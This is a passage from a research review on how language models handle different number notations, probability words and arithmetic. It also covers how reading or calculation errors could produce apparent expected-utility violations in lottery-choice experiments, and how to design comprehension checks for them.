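The most systematic evidence on equivalent notations comes from word problems. Atta-Duncan generated 3,600 problems with exact answers about lengths, volumes, speeds and shares of a tank's capacity. He then rewrote the quantities in five ways, changing decimals to fractions, decimals to percentages, digits to number words, whole numbers to scientific notation, and measurements to smaller units. He applied each change to 1,000 problems, bringing the total to 8,600 prompts. He tested five publicly downloadable models, two of which were the same model compressed to different degrees.

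Atta-Duncan distinguishes correctness from invariance. A model is invariant on a problem if it gives the same answer to every version, and it is correct on every version only if that answer is also right. For example, a model that always took a quarter to be 0.3, however the prompt expressed it, would be invariant but wrong.

| System | Right in standard form | Right in every form | Points lost with percentages | Points lost with fractions |
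|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | −0.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 94.2% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 93.5% | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 0.2 | 9.3 |

Accuracy on the standard form ranged from .969 to .996, but the share of problems that a system got right in every form was only .848 to .981. Invariance was almost the same, at .851 to .981, because the systems gave the same wrong answer in every form on at most 0.3% of problems. In this benchmark, then, when a system gave the same answer in every form, that answer was nearly always right.

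Rewriting decimals as percentages lowered no system's score by more than 1.4 points, while fractions lowered the scores of four of the five systems by 6 to 9 points. This favours percentages or decimals over fractions for a lottery experiment. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because percentages appeared in one type of problem and fractions in five. Fractions also make the calculation harder, so some of the loss probably comes from arithmetic errors on correctly read numbers. Mistral's typical answer grew from 12 tokens to 109 when the problem contained fractions, which fits that explanation.

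A model's average accuracy can also be similar in two notations even when it gets different problems right in each. Mistral's accuracy was 91.6% with decimals and 91.4% with percentages, but it got 44 problems right only in decimals and 42 only in percentages, a total of 86 out of 1,000. Similarly, a model's average risk aversion could stay the same across two notations while many of its individual choices changed. Violations of expected utility depend on individual choices, so researchers need to compare answers lottery by lottery.

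Mistral's errors with smaller units hint at where such mistakes arise. In one problem, it had to give the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It multiplied correctly and wrote 3,630 centimetres, but then answered 3,630 metres. It had read the unit but failed to convert it. A percent sign is also a kind of unit, meaning hundredths. A model that dropped it from "an 80% chance of 4,000" would value the gamble at 320,000 and prefer it to almost any sure amount. Dropping it from both options in pair 2 would not affect the choice, because both values would grow by the same factor.

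### Failures created by the scoring program

Scientific notation at first seemed to cause the worst failures in Atta-Duncan's experiment because the scoring program rejected answers such as 1.494 × 10^4 litres. By that original scoring, the systems answered between 0.5% and 34.7% of the problems in scientific notation correctly. The instructions asked for a number and a unit without specifying a notation, and the systems tended to answer these problems in scientific notation too. The parser, the part of the program that extracts the answer, accepted 14940 and 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4.

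Atta-Duncan then applied a fixed set of rules that removed bold type, ignored capitalization in the answer label and rewrote the multiplication form as e-notation. Mistral's score on these problems rose from 0.5% to 99.6%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 1.7% to 98.8%. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B reached 90.2% and 88.6%, but many of their remaining failures were answers that hit the length limit. They scored 98.6% and 99.6% when those answers were excluded.

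The same fault could distort an experiment on risk. The square-root chooser values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,560. If a model gave this value as "2.56 × 10³" and the program kept only the first number, the recorded certainty equivalent would be 2.56, and the model would appear extremely risk averse. If it replied this way only when the prompt used scientific notation, the format would seem to have a large effect on risk attitudes, even though the model had read the lottery correctly and valued it consistently. Atta-Duncan's experience suggests checking a sample of raw answers in each format before interpreting differences between formats.

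### Unfamiliar notations

Yang and colleagues tested whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation separately, and required models to answer without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, added whole numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly and short decimals about 90% of the time. Even the better models averaged below 20% accuracy with fractions and scientific notation, again for the shortest numbers.

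Yang and colleagues' results show that fractions lagged behind decimals, but they are poor evidence that a current model would misread the simple fractions in a typical lottery. Adding or multiplying fractions is much harder than recognizing 1/4. The results are also dated. Ni ran the same benchmark on newer models, and GPT-5.4 scored 76.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and Gemini 3, with minimal reasoning, scored 92.5%. These scores cover all tasks and notations with numbers of ordinary length.

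Reddy and colleagues found a sharper gap between recognizing a number and using it. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the digits of 20 scripts, such as Bengali and Thai. Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could convert most of these numerals into ordinary digits, with average accuracies from 77% to 92%. But when they calculated with the unfamiliar digits directly, accuracy fell by an average of about 66% to 87%. Including a table of equivalent digits in the prompt helped more than any other change tried. A model can evidently identify a number in one task and fail to use it in another, so a control that tests reading with a separate question can miss this failure.

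Changing only the punctuation also lowered accuracy. North Americans write 922,436.38, while people in much of Europe and Latin America write 922.436,38. In Reddy and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer with the European form were about a tenth of those with the North American form. They suggest that models may encounter groups of digits separated by periods mostly in internet addresses, which aren't used for arithmetic. Most of the models did much better when any style of answer was accepted, so some of the difficulty was in writing the answer in the same style. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, but describing the format made little difference.

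Confusion between decimal and thousands separators is more likely to affect payoffs than probabilities. A prize of "4.000" means four thousand to a German reader and four to an American one. A model that switched between the two conventions would seem to have very unstable preferences, even if it read every percentage correctly.

### Probability words

Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" have no exact numerical equivalent, so strict format invariance does not apply to them. Even summaries of human usage give different numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a comparison of models and people, pools earlier studies and puts "unlikely" at 19.8%. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human figures from a different study, which put it at 25%. These two figures differ by about as much as the two probabilities in pair 2.

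Researchers can ask a model directly what probability a word conveys. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

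Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an answer that was 4.5 points from the starting number on average. Four small models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time. Even for the best model, replacing a probability with a word it chose itself introduces an average error about as large as the gap between the two options in pair 2.

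Wang and colleagues inferred the words' meanings from choices instead. The model chose between a stated chance p of winning $100 and a chance described by a word, such as "likely to win $100". Both options paid the same amount, so a model that prefers more money should take whichever chance it thinks is greater, whatever the shape of its utility function. The researchers varied p from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points and recorded how often the model took the stated chance at each value. The word's estimated probability is the value of p at which the model took the stated chance half the time.

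This point usually falls between two of the tested values, so they drew a straight line between the nearest results:

p(word) = [(n − c₁)p₂ + (c₂ − n)p₁] / (c₂ − c₁)

Here n is half the number of trials at each probability, and c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of times the model took the stated chance at p₁ and p₂. Suppose a model takes the stated chance in 100 of 256 trials at 35% and 160 of 256 trials at 45%. Then n is 128, and the word's estimated probability is (28 × 45 + 32 × 35)/60, or about 39.7%.

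| Chooser | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the figures Wang and colleagues use | 80% | 25% | 105% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5% | 38.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.0% | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.4% | 19.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 50.1% | 2.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 2.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

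Wang and colleagues' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" give limited support to their conclusion that models order probability words consistently and roughly agree with people. Every model treated "likely" as a probability well below 80%, and Qwen2.5-7B treated an "unlikely" win as more probable than a "likely" one.

The lowest estimates are also hard to interpret. The smallest chance on offer was 5%, so an estimate of 2.5% probably means that the model took the 5% chance every time and the formula placed the switch halfway between 0% and 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimate of 2.5% for "unlikely" may therefore reflect a dislike of ambiguity, with the model preferring any definite figure to a vague description, rather than how it understood the word.

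The sums in the table fit that explanation. A chooser who dislikes vagueness would discount both "likely" and "unlikely", whereas one who only disagreed with people about where the boundary between them lies might give one word a higher value and the other a lower one. When Petridis and colleagues asked models directly, the probabilities for the two words added up to about 96% on average. The values implied by models' choices in Wang and colleagues' study added up to less than 76% for six of the seven models. The two studies tested mostly different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. A habit of picking the first option could also explain the low sums, because the published prompt lists the stated chance first and labels it K.

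Wang and colleagues then put the words into lotteries. They took 35 choices from an experiment on people, fitted prospect theory to the models' answers, replaced some percentages with words and fitted it again. A lottery with a 30% and a 70% outcome needs two words, so they chose a pair and rescaled its estimated probabilities to add up to 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 30% and 70% with "likely" and "almost certain", whose estimated probabilities of 41.8% and 87.9% rescale to 32% and 68%. The resulting lottery described winning $40 as "likely" and winning $10 as "almost certain", though only one of the two could happen.

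In Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted weighting function gave a 10% chance a weight of about 13% when all the probabilities were numbers, and about 19% when the riskier option's probabilities were in words. Prospect theory's average prediction error also rose, from 0.16 to 0.22, above the limit of 0.20 that Wang and colleagues set for a reliable fit. Replacing only the safer option's probabilities with words had less effect on the weighting.

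Wang and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence that models treat equivalent probabilities differently when they appear as words. But some of the words were not close to equivalent to the percentages they replaced. By the published estimates, the words that stood for 10% and 90% rescale to 26% and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and to 32% and 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The fitting used the rescaled values, which partly corrects for this, but the models were still choosing between different lotteries. An earlier set of longer phrases had worked so badly that the researchers dropped it. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, chose a 15% chance of $100 over an option described as "extremely certain" to pay the same amount.

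The experiment is good evidence that a probability word cannot stand in for a number when researchers measure a model's attitude to risk. It does not show how much of the change comes from misreading the word, disliking vague odds or facing a lottery whose described probabilities do not add up to 100%. For the replacement test, Wang and colleagues used five small open models and told them to answer without reasoning, so current models may behave differently.

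### Natural frequencies

Psychologists have found that people solve some probability problems much better with counts of cases (natural frequencies) than with percentages. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, gives an example from a children's puzzle. A card lies next to a cat 90% of the time. When the card is there, the cat falsely denies it 20% of the time. When the card is elsewhere, the cat truthfully reports this 90% of the time. The cat says the card is not next to it, and the solver must work out how likely the card is to be there anyway.

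With probabilities, this takes Bayes' rule:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.27 = 2/3.

In counts, the card is next to the cat in 90 of 100 cases, and the cat denies it in 18 of those 90. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat says so in 9. The cat therefore says the card is not next to it 27 times, and in 18 of those the card is next to it.

The counts, 18 and 9, can be compared directly because they already reflect how common each situation is. The 20% and the second 90% are shares of groups of different sizes, and comparing them ignores that one group is nine times as large as the other. Araya cites research in which children aged roughly nine to twelve failed at such problems when given percentages but improved steadily with age when given frequencies, until the oldest did as well as adults using percentages.

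Araya gave the card puzzle to models that write out their reasoning. The models did not use natural frequencies on their own, and when he told them to, they did so inconsistently and tended to return to symbolic calculation. He tested how models explain one puzzle, so his results don't show whether natural frequencies make their answers more accurate.

The benefit for people does not carry over directly to a simple lottery. "A 20% chance of 4,000" involves no evidence to take into account and no second group to weigh, so "20 in 100" gives the same information in the same form. Counts may even introduce an error, if a chooser compares 9 in 100 with 1 in 10 by looking only at the 9 and the 1. They could help more with a lottery in stages, though the task there is to multiply probabilities rather than update a belief. If pair 2 appears as a 25% chance of reaching an 80% chance of 4,000, a reader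 can imagine 100 attempts, of which 25 reach the second stage and 20 win.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of risky choices across models, describes each lottery either by its stated probabilities or by a history of 20 or 100 random draws from it. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because the payoffs in a history vary by chance. For a lottery that pays 20% of the time, only about 22% of 20-draw histories contain exactly four wins. A model could therefore read a history perfectly and still have good reason to choose differently than it would from the stated probabilities.

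### What a format effect proves

Suppose a model chooses the 4,000 lottery in pair 2 when the probabilities are written as 25% and 20%, but the 3,000 lottery when they are written as "1 in 4" and "1 in 5". The lotteries are the same, so the choice must also depend on something else, which could be randomness. If the square-root chooser with a precision of 0.5 answers the same pair 2 question twice, its answers will differ about 47% of the time. Evidence of a format effect therefore requires repeated answers in each notation and a difference between notations larger than the variation within each one.

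Once tests establish that a model answers differently when the same probabilities are written as percentages and as frequencies, at least one set of answers does not reflect a preference, but the difference does not show which. The model may have misread the percentages, the frequencies or both. Even if percentages are more familiar, answers to "25%" are not inherently a better guide to the model's preferences than answers to "1 in 4".

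Atta-Duncan gave 120 of his arithmetic problems, which have known answers, to the five systems in three formats each. Across two ways of sampling the answers, the three formats produced differing answers in 122 of 1,200 cases, and the most common answer was right in 121 of those. Offering a lottery in several notations and taking the most common choice would probably be less reliable. Different mistakes in arithmetic usually lead to different wrong numbers, so the right answer tends to win the vote. But a choice between two lotteries has only two possible answers, so separate misreadings can easily agree. Even a model that chose at random would make the same choice in all three formats a quarter of the time.

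A better reason to trust a format is that the model makes fewer mistakes with it on questions with known answers. This criterion would favour percentages over fractions for most of Atta-Duncan's systems, but it assumes that a model that calculates reliably with a format also reads it correctly when choosing between lotteries. Reddy and colleagues found a gap between recognizing numbers and using them, which is a reason to test that assumption for each model.

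## Arithmetic errors and their link to choice

Someone who reads a lottery's probability correctly must still combine it with the payoff to work out what the lottery is worth, then compare that value with the other option's. An error in either step can reverse the choice, just as misreading the probability can. The closer the options are in value, the smaller the error needed to reverse it.

### Multiplication, addition and comparison

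A lottery that pays x with probability p and y otherwise has an expected value of px + (1 − p)y. Calculating it takes two multiplications and an addition, plus a subtraction if only one probability is given. The chooser must then compare the two options' expected values. If y is zero, the calculation is a single multiplication, and a sure amount needs no calculation. A risk-neutral chooser must therefore do one multiplication in pair 1 (0.8 × 4,000) and two in pair 2.

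The products in pair 2 are 0.25 × 3,000 = 750 and 0.2 × 4,000 = 800. A 7% error in either one can reverse their order, because 7% more than 750 is 802.5 and 7% less than 800 is 744. If the larger prize were 8,000, its product would be 1,600, and an error in the 750 would have to more than double it to reverse the order. Researchers can't avoid close choices, though, because lopsided ones reveal little about a chooser's attitude to risk.

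In pair 1, 3,200 is also 6.7% more than 3,000, but pair 2 has two products that can go wrong. Suppose each product has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The risk-neutral chooser then wrongly takes the 3,000 option about 10% of the time in pair 1 and 18% of the time in pair 2. This chooser shows the common ratio effect 8% of the time and the opposite violation 16% of the time. When the noise entered the square-root chooser's final comparison, the common ratio effect was more frequent than the opposite violation. The pattern of violations that calculation errors produce therefore depends on the step at which the errors enter.

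### Numeracy tests with and without written reasoning

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested these operations separately on eight models from 2025. Each task had 500 problems, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use a calculator, and ran several of the models both with maximum reasoning and with little or none. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of the models.

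| Model | Reasoning | Finding the largest or smallest number | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 98.8 | 76.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 100.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 99.8 | 74.6 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Maximal | 99.8 | 92.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 100.0 | 82.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 100.0 | 91.0 | 42.2 |

Without reasoning, the models were nearly perfect at comparison but poor at multiplication. Reasoning improved multiplication, but GPT-5's average output per multiplication rose from 21 tokens with minimal reasoning to 8,749 with maximal reasoning.

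Multiplication is harder than addition because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Working out 34 × 96 takes four small products (24, 180, 360 and 2,700), which add up to 3,264. A model that answers immediately has to produce the leading digits before it has written down any of these products. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 small products, while adding them takes 15 columns.

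Few lotteries need products that long, and whether an error changes a choice also depends on its size. Kreitner and colleagues also scored how many leading digits each model got right. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average score implies that a typical wrong product was off by about 0.25%. An error that small would not reverse the order of 750 and 800, although some errors could have been much larger than the average suggests.

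Language models may struggle with arithmetic partly because numbers are split into several tokens. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch with an encoding that turns each number into a single token, based on the 64-bit binary format in which computers store decimals. These models got 97.8% of products exactly right, compared with 78.4% for models that received one digit per token and 29.0% for models that received up to three digits per token. They did not test the encoding in a large model.

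Ni's tests of newer models show that reasoning can also lower accuracy. On basic number problems of ordinary length, high reasoning lowered Gemini 3's score from 92.5% to 86.4%. On longer ones, it raised the score from 63.4% to 85.0%. Overall, it used 21 times as many tokens. Lottery sums are mostly easy, like the ordinary-length problems on which high reasoning lowered accuracy.

A model's accuracy on bare sums is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the same sums in a text. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score of Ni's three models on the basic problems but the highest, 96.8%, on school word problems with altered numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on those word problems, and Gemini 3 scored 26.4% with minimal reasoning and 78.2% with high reasoning. Some of these differences may come from answer format or scoring rather than arithmetic. Claude's results suggest this, because it scored higher,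 at 85.5%, on a version with an extra clause that should have made the problems harder. Researchers who want to know whether a model can value lotteries should therefore test it on lotteries. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, so the published error rates are probably too high for current ones.

### Reasoning models and expected value

Numeracy tests do not show whether models that calculate better also choose differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of lotteries. Seven models were commercial, seven were open, and six were intermediate training versions of open models. The table shows the pairs as gains, and any remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing. Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses.

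| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values (A, B) | Square-root utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.26, 0.40 |
| Medium stakes | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00, 32.64 | 3.30, 3.33 |
| High stakes | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000, 3,500 | 56.6, 59.2 |

The medium-stakes pair is a near-tie in which an error of little more than 1% reverses the order of the expected values.

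Each model answered six questions with stated probabilities and 48 with past payoffs. The researchers varied the option order and the kind of explanation they asked for, which made 324 questions per model, and asked each one ten times. They correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary chooser that always maximizes expected value.

Among the commercial models, the choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the expected-value maximizer. The correlations for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the maximizer's, and no commercial model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's.

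When options were presented as histories of payoffs, every commercial model moved away from expected value, and the conversational models moved much further than the reasoning models. People moved slightly towards it. Valuing a history means averaging a list of payoffs instead of multiplying by a probability. But many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the sum was probably not the main obstacle.

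### Risk aversion and the expected-value yardstick

A correlation near 1 is good evidence that a model calculated correctly, since frequent mistakes would have led to other choices. A low correlation is ambiguous because it could come from mistakes or from different preferences. For example, the square-root chooser makes no mistakes but takes option B in all three gain pairs, while the expected-value maximizer takes option A at medium and high stakes.

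The result for losses depends on the chooser's utility function. If losing x has a utility of −√x, the chooser takes option A in all three loss pairs, while the expected-value maximizer takes B at medium and high stakes. This chooser satisfies expected utility but disagrees with the maximizer on four of the six questions with stated probabilities. Counting option A as 1 and option B as 0, the correlation between their answers is −0.33, lower than the figure for people. A chooser who is sufficiently risk averse about both gains and losses also satisfies expected utility, but takes option B every time and agrees with the maximizer on only half the questions.

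Other results make error a more likely explanation for at least some of the gap. The conversational models' choices depended strongly on which option came first, which a preference between lotteries cannot explain. Their choices also changed when the gains became losses, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that always chose option B would get the lowest possible score on the study's measure of consistency between gains and losses.

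Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, with separate precision parameters for gains and losses. Among open models that come in two versions, the conversational version had much lower precision. The table gives the fitted values for questions with stated probabilities, on a scale capped at 1,000.

| Conversational version | Gains, losses | Reasoning version | Gains, losses |
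|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57, 0.01 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000, 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56, 0.01 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726, 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215, 121 | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000, 1,000 |

A value of 0.01 means that the fit treats the choices as practically random. The exact numbers are unreliable because six questions are not enough to determine four parameters. For GPT-5.1, the published estimate of the utility exponent is 0.87, which is outside its published 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

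Ge and colleagues conclude from the paired models that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two groups. However, the "thinking" versions have this training and also work problems out before answering, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The Olmo pair suggests that working problems out first matters. Its conversational version started from an early copy of the reasoning version and so had some of the same training, but it still chose less consistently.

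Reasoning might also bring choices closer to expected value because expected value is the easiest valuation to write out, whereas the square-root chooser would have to calculate roots. A mildly risk-averse model might stop acting on that aversion once it starts calculating, simply because its written calculation doesn't include it. Reasoning would then change how the model ranks the lotteries, not just how accurately it does the arithmetic.

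The instructions asked for a letter alone, a letter and a one-sentence explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Most models' choices were closer to expected value when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved the choices away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation moved its choices further from expected value. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed their choices.

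Ge and colleagues suggest that a mathematical prompt may only make conversational models wordier. They also acknowledge that they did not control whether the choice or the explanation came first. If a model chose first, the mathematics could only justify that choice. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether calculation helps. Prompts that let a model finish calculating before it chooses, or that give it the result, are a better test.

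### Calculating correctly and choosing otherwise

A model can also complete the calculation and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often this happened in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024. The model repeatedly chose between buttons that gave random rewards, without knowing each button's average. To do well, it had to try unfamiliar buttons as well as return to those that had given the highest rewards.

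The researchers asked the model to follow a standard method for this problem, the upper confidence bound. The method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer tries, and picks the button with the highest score. The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and then choose. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

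These choices were errors because the model had a stated goal and method. The same gap would be harder to interpret in a lottery question. Suppose a model writes that the two options in pair 2 are worth 750 and 800, but takes the 750. It may have failed to act on its own calculation, or it may be risk averse and treat expected value as only part of the answer. The square-root chooser could write the same two numbers and make the same choice.

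The gap may also be smaller when there is nothing to explore. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, its results came close to those of the standard method. This suggests that its main weakness was a reluctance to try unfamiliar options, a problem that does not arise when all of a lottery's probabilities and payoffs are given. Gemma 2 is small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a leading model would do this.

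### Numeracy and odd valuations in people

If departures from expected value came mainly from poor arithmetic, people who are better with numbers should depart from it less, and on the whole they do. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation*, a 2024 study of choices such as that between an 80% chance of $4 and a sure $3, cites a series of experiments in which people with higher numeracy chose more in line with expected value.

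People who are better with numbers are not necessarily less cautious, however. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* (2015) found that people with higher numeracy relied more on differences in expected value, with correlations of 0.27 for gains and 0.23 for losses. Numeracy had no significant correlation with their risk premiums, the expected value they would give up to avoid risk. The paper notes that other researchers did find such a link.

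In some tasks, numeracy even strengthens an odd valuation. In the best-known case, one group rates the attractiveness of a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no penalty for losing. Another group rates the same bet, except that losing costs 5 cents. The second bet is worse, with an expected value of $1.71 instead of $1.75, but it tends to get higher ratings. This is called the bets effect, and Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2019) report in *The loss-bet paradox* that highly numerate people are more prone to it. Their four studies included accountants and actuaries as well as the general public, so poor numeracy is not a plausible cause.

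One explanation is that numerate people get a clearer feeling from comparing numbers. A win of $9 is hard to judge alone but looks excellent beside a loss of 5 cents. *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People?* (2018) describes evidence that the clarity of such feelings accounts for part of the effect. The same tendency can also help highly numerate people, who more often prefer a bowl with one winning jelly bean in 10 to one with nine in 100 and report clearer feelings about the bowl with the better odds.

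Each person usually rates only one of the bets, so the ratings don't show that anyone would prefer the worse bet if offered both. The two groups may use the rating scale differently, with one comparing its bet to bets that can only win and the other to bets that can also lose. This is a good reason to be careful when asking language models for ratings instead of choices.

Other evidence on numeracy is also mixed. Zhu and Feldman repeated four earlier experiments in 2022, including the one on the bets effect. They found support for numeracy's link with the bets effect and with framing effects, which are changes in choice when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. Earlier work had linked numeracy to weaker framing effects, but *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing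 effects from decision-making under political risk* (2024) found stronger ones among more numerate people when they chose between deals that would gain or lose jobs. Better arithmetic can therefore remove some departures from the standard theory and leave or strengthen others.

### Arithmetic-GPT

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested whether a small model trained only on arithmetic could help predict people's decisions. The model, Arithmetic-GPT, had about 10 million parameters and learned from a million equations, each adding or subtracting two products like those in an expected-value calculation.

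In one version of the training data, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. In another, they followed estimates of how often people meet them in daily life, so small amounts and probabilities near 0 or 1 were the most frequent. Each version also had a copy in which the answers had random plus or minus signs.

After training, Zhu and colleagues gave the model the calculations for lotteries that people had chosen between in earlier experiments. They recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its input, and fitted a regression to predict the people's choices from them. The table shows how much of the variation in choices each method explained in the largest set of lotteries.

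| Basis for prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, equal frequencies | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday frequencies, random signs | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Neural network trained on the human choices | 82.7% |

The gap between the trained and untrained versions shows that learning arithmetic produced information that helps predict people's choices. The comparison with prospect theory is less fair, because prospect theory has only a few adjustable numbers, whereas the regression could use three lists of 320 numbers for each choice.

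Zhu and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to one dimension and found curves much like those of prospect theory. When the model was trained on everyday frequencies, the curve for probabilities resembled a weighting function fitted to people, and the curve for amounts flattened as the amounts grew. Both curves were less distorted in the version trained on equal frequencies. Since that version predicted people's choices almost as well, the human-like curves can't explain much of the model's success.

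The experiment makes it plausible that some apparent biases could arise from learning arithmetic on unevenly distributed numbers, without any human examples of biased choice. It does not show that people's biases arise that way, or that arithmetic errors cause expected-utility violations in large language models. Arithmetic-GPT never chose between lotteries itself, and a regression fitted to human choices turned its embeddings into predictions.

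For Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, a regression on its embeddings of the lottery descriptions explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices, but the model's own choices explained only 14.2%. A model can therefore contain information that helps predict people's choices without that information determining its own answers.

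## Comprehension checks, dominance tests and stated confidence

A direct way to look for errors is to ask a model comprehension questions about each lottery, then check whether its violations persist among the lotteries for which it answered correctly. If the common ratio effect disappears in those lotteries, misunderstanding is a plausible cause. If it persists, either the model has a preference that violates expected utility or the questions failed to detect the error.

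### Questions about each lottery

Experiments on people often test comprehension only once, before the choices begin. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) showed participants a sample lottery, asked for the probability of winning 30 coins, and excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions more than once. This screens out people who misunderstand the instructions, but it can't show whether the others read each later lottery correctly. An item-level check tests comprehension of every lottery. For pair 2, a researcher could ask a model four questions.

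| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| On average, the 4,000 lottery pays once in how many draws? | 5 | A misread probability |
| Which option is more likely to pay? | The 3,000 lottery | A misreading or a faulty comparison |
| What is the expected value of each option? | 750 and 800 | A misreading or a wrong calculation |
| Could the amount you receive vary, whichever option you choose? | Yes | Mistaking a lottery for a sure amount |

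The first question asks for "once in how many" because a model could answer "20 in 100" by copying digits from the prompt. The second and fourth have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will often pass unless the researcher repeats them with different lotteries.

The expected-value question needs to be scored separately because some people may not need to know a lottery's average payoff to choose. Bernheim and colleagues point out that omitting the question misses errors among people who do need it, while including it can wrongly label the others as confused. Asking a model the question may also signal that the researcher wants the option with the higher expected value.

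### The same conversation or a fresh one

If a model answers comprehension questions before it chooses, its answers become part of the text its choice is based on. A model that has just written that the expected values are 750 and 800 may choose the lottery with the 4,000 prize when it would otherwise have chosen the other. Asking after the choice avoids this, but the questions then stay in the conversation and may affect the next choice. A researcher can prevent that by copying the conversation, asking the questions in the copy and continuing with the original, which is impossible with a person.

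Asking comprehension questions in a fresh conversation also does not affect the choice. It tests whether the model can read the lottery, but not whether it did so when it chose. Reddy and colleagues' results with unfamiliar digits show that these can differ. Questions asked after the choice have a similar weakness when the choice was a single letter, because the model does new processing to answer them and may read the lottery correctly even if it failed to the first time.

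Earlier text can have a large effect on a model's choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 took a gamble with a lower expected value than the sure option 10% of the time in a condition labelled "single" and 26% in one labelled "memory", presumably because earlier trials stayed in the conversation. Presenting the same lotteries with and without the comprehension questions is therefore a useful check. If the choices are similar, the questions probably had little effect.

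### Discarding misunderstood lotteries

Discarding the lotteries on which a model failed a check may leave an unrepresentative set of choices. Suppose a model calculates expected values in half of its conversations and goes by a rough impression in the others. When it calculates, it passes every check and chooses the 4,000 lottery in both pairs. When it goes by impression, it reads every number correctly and always shows the common ratio effect, but it fails the expected-value question half the time.

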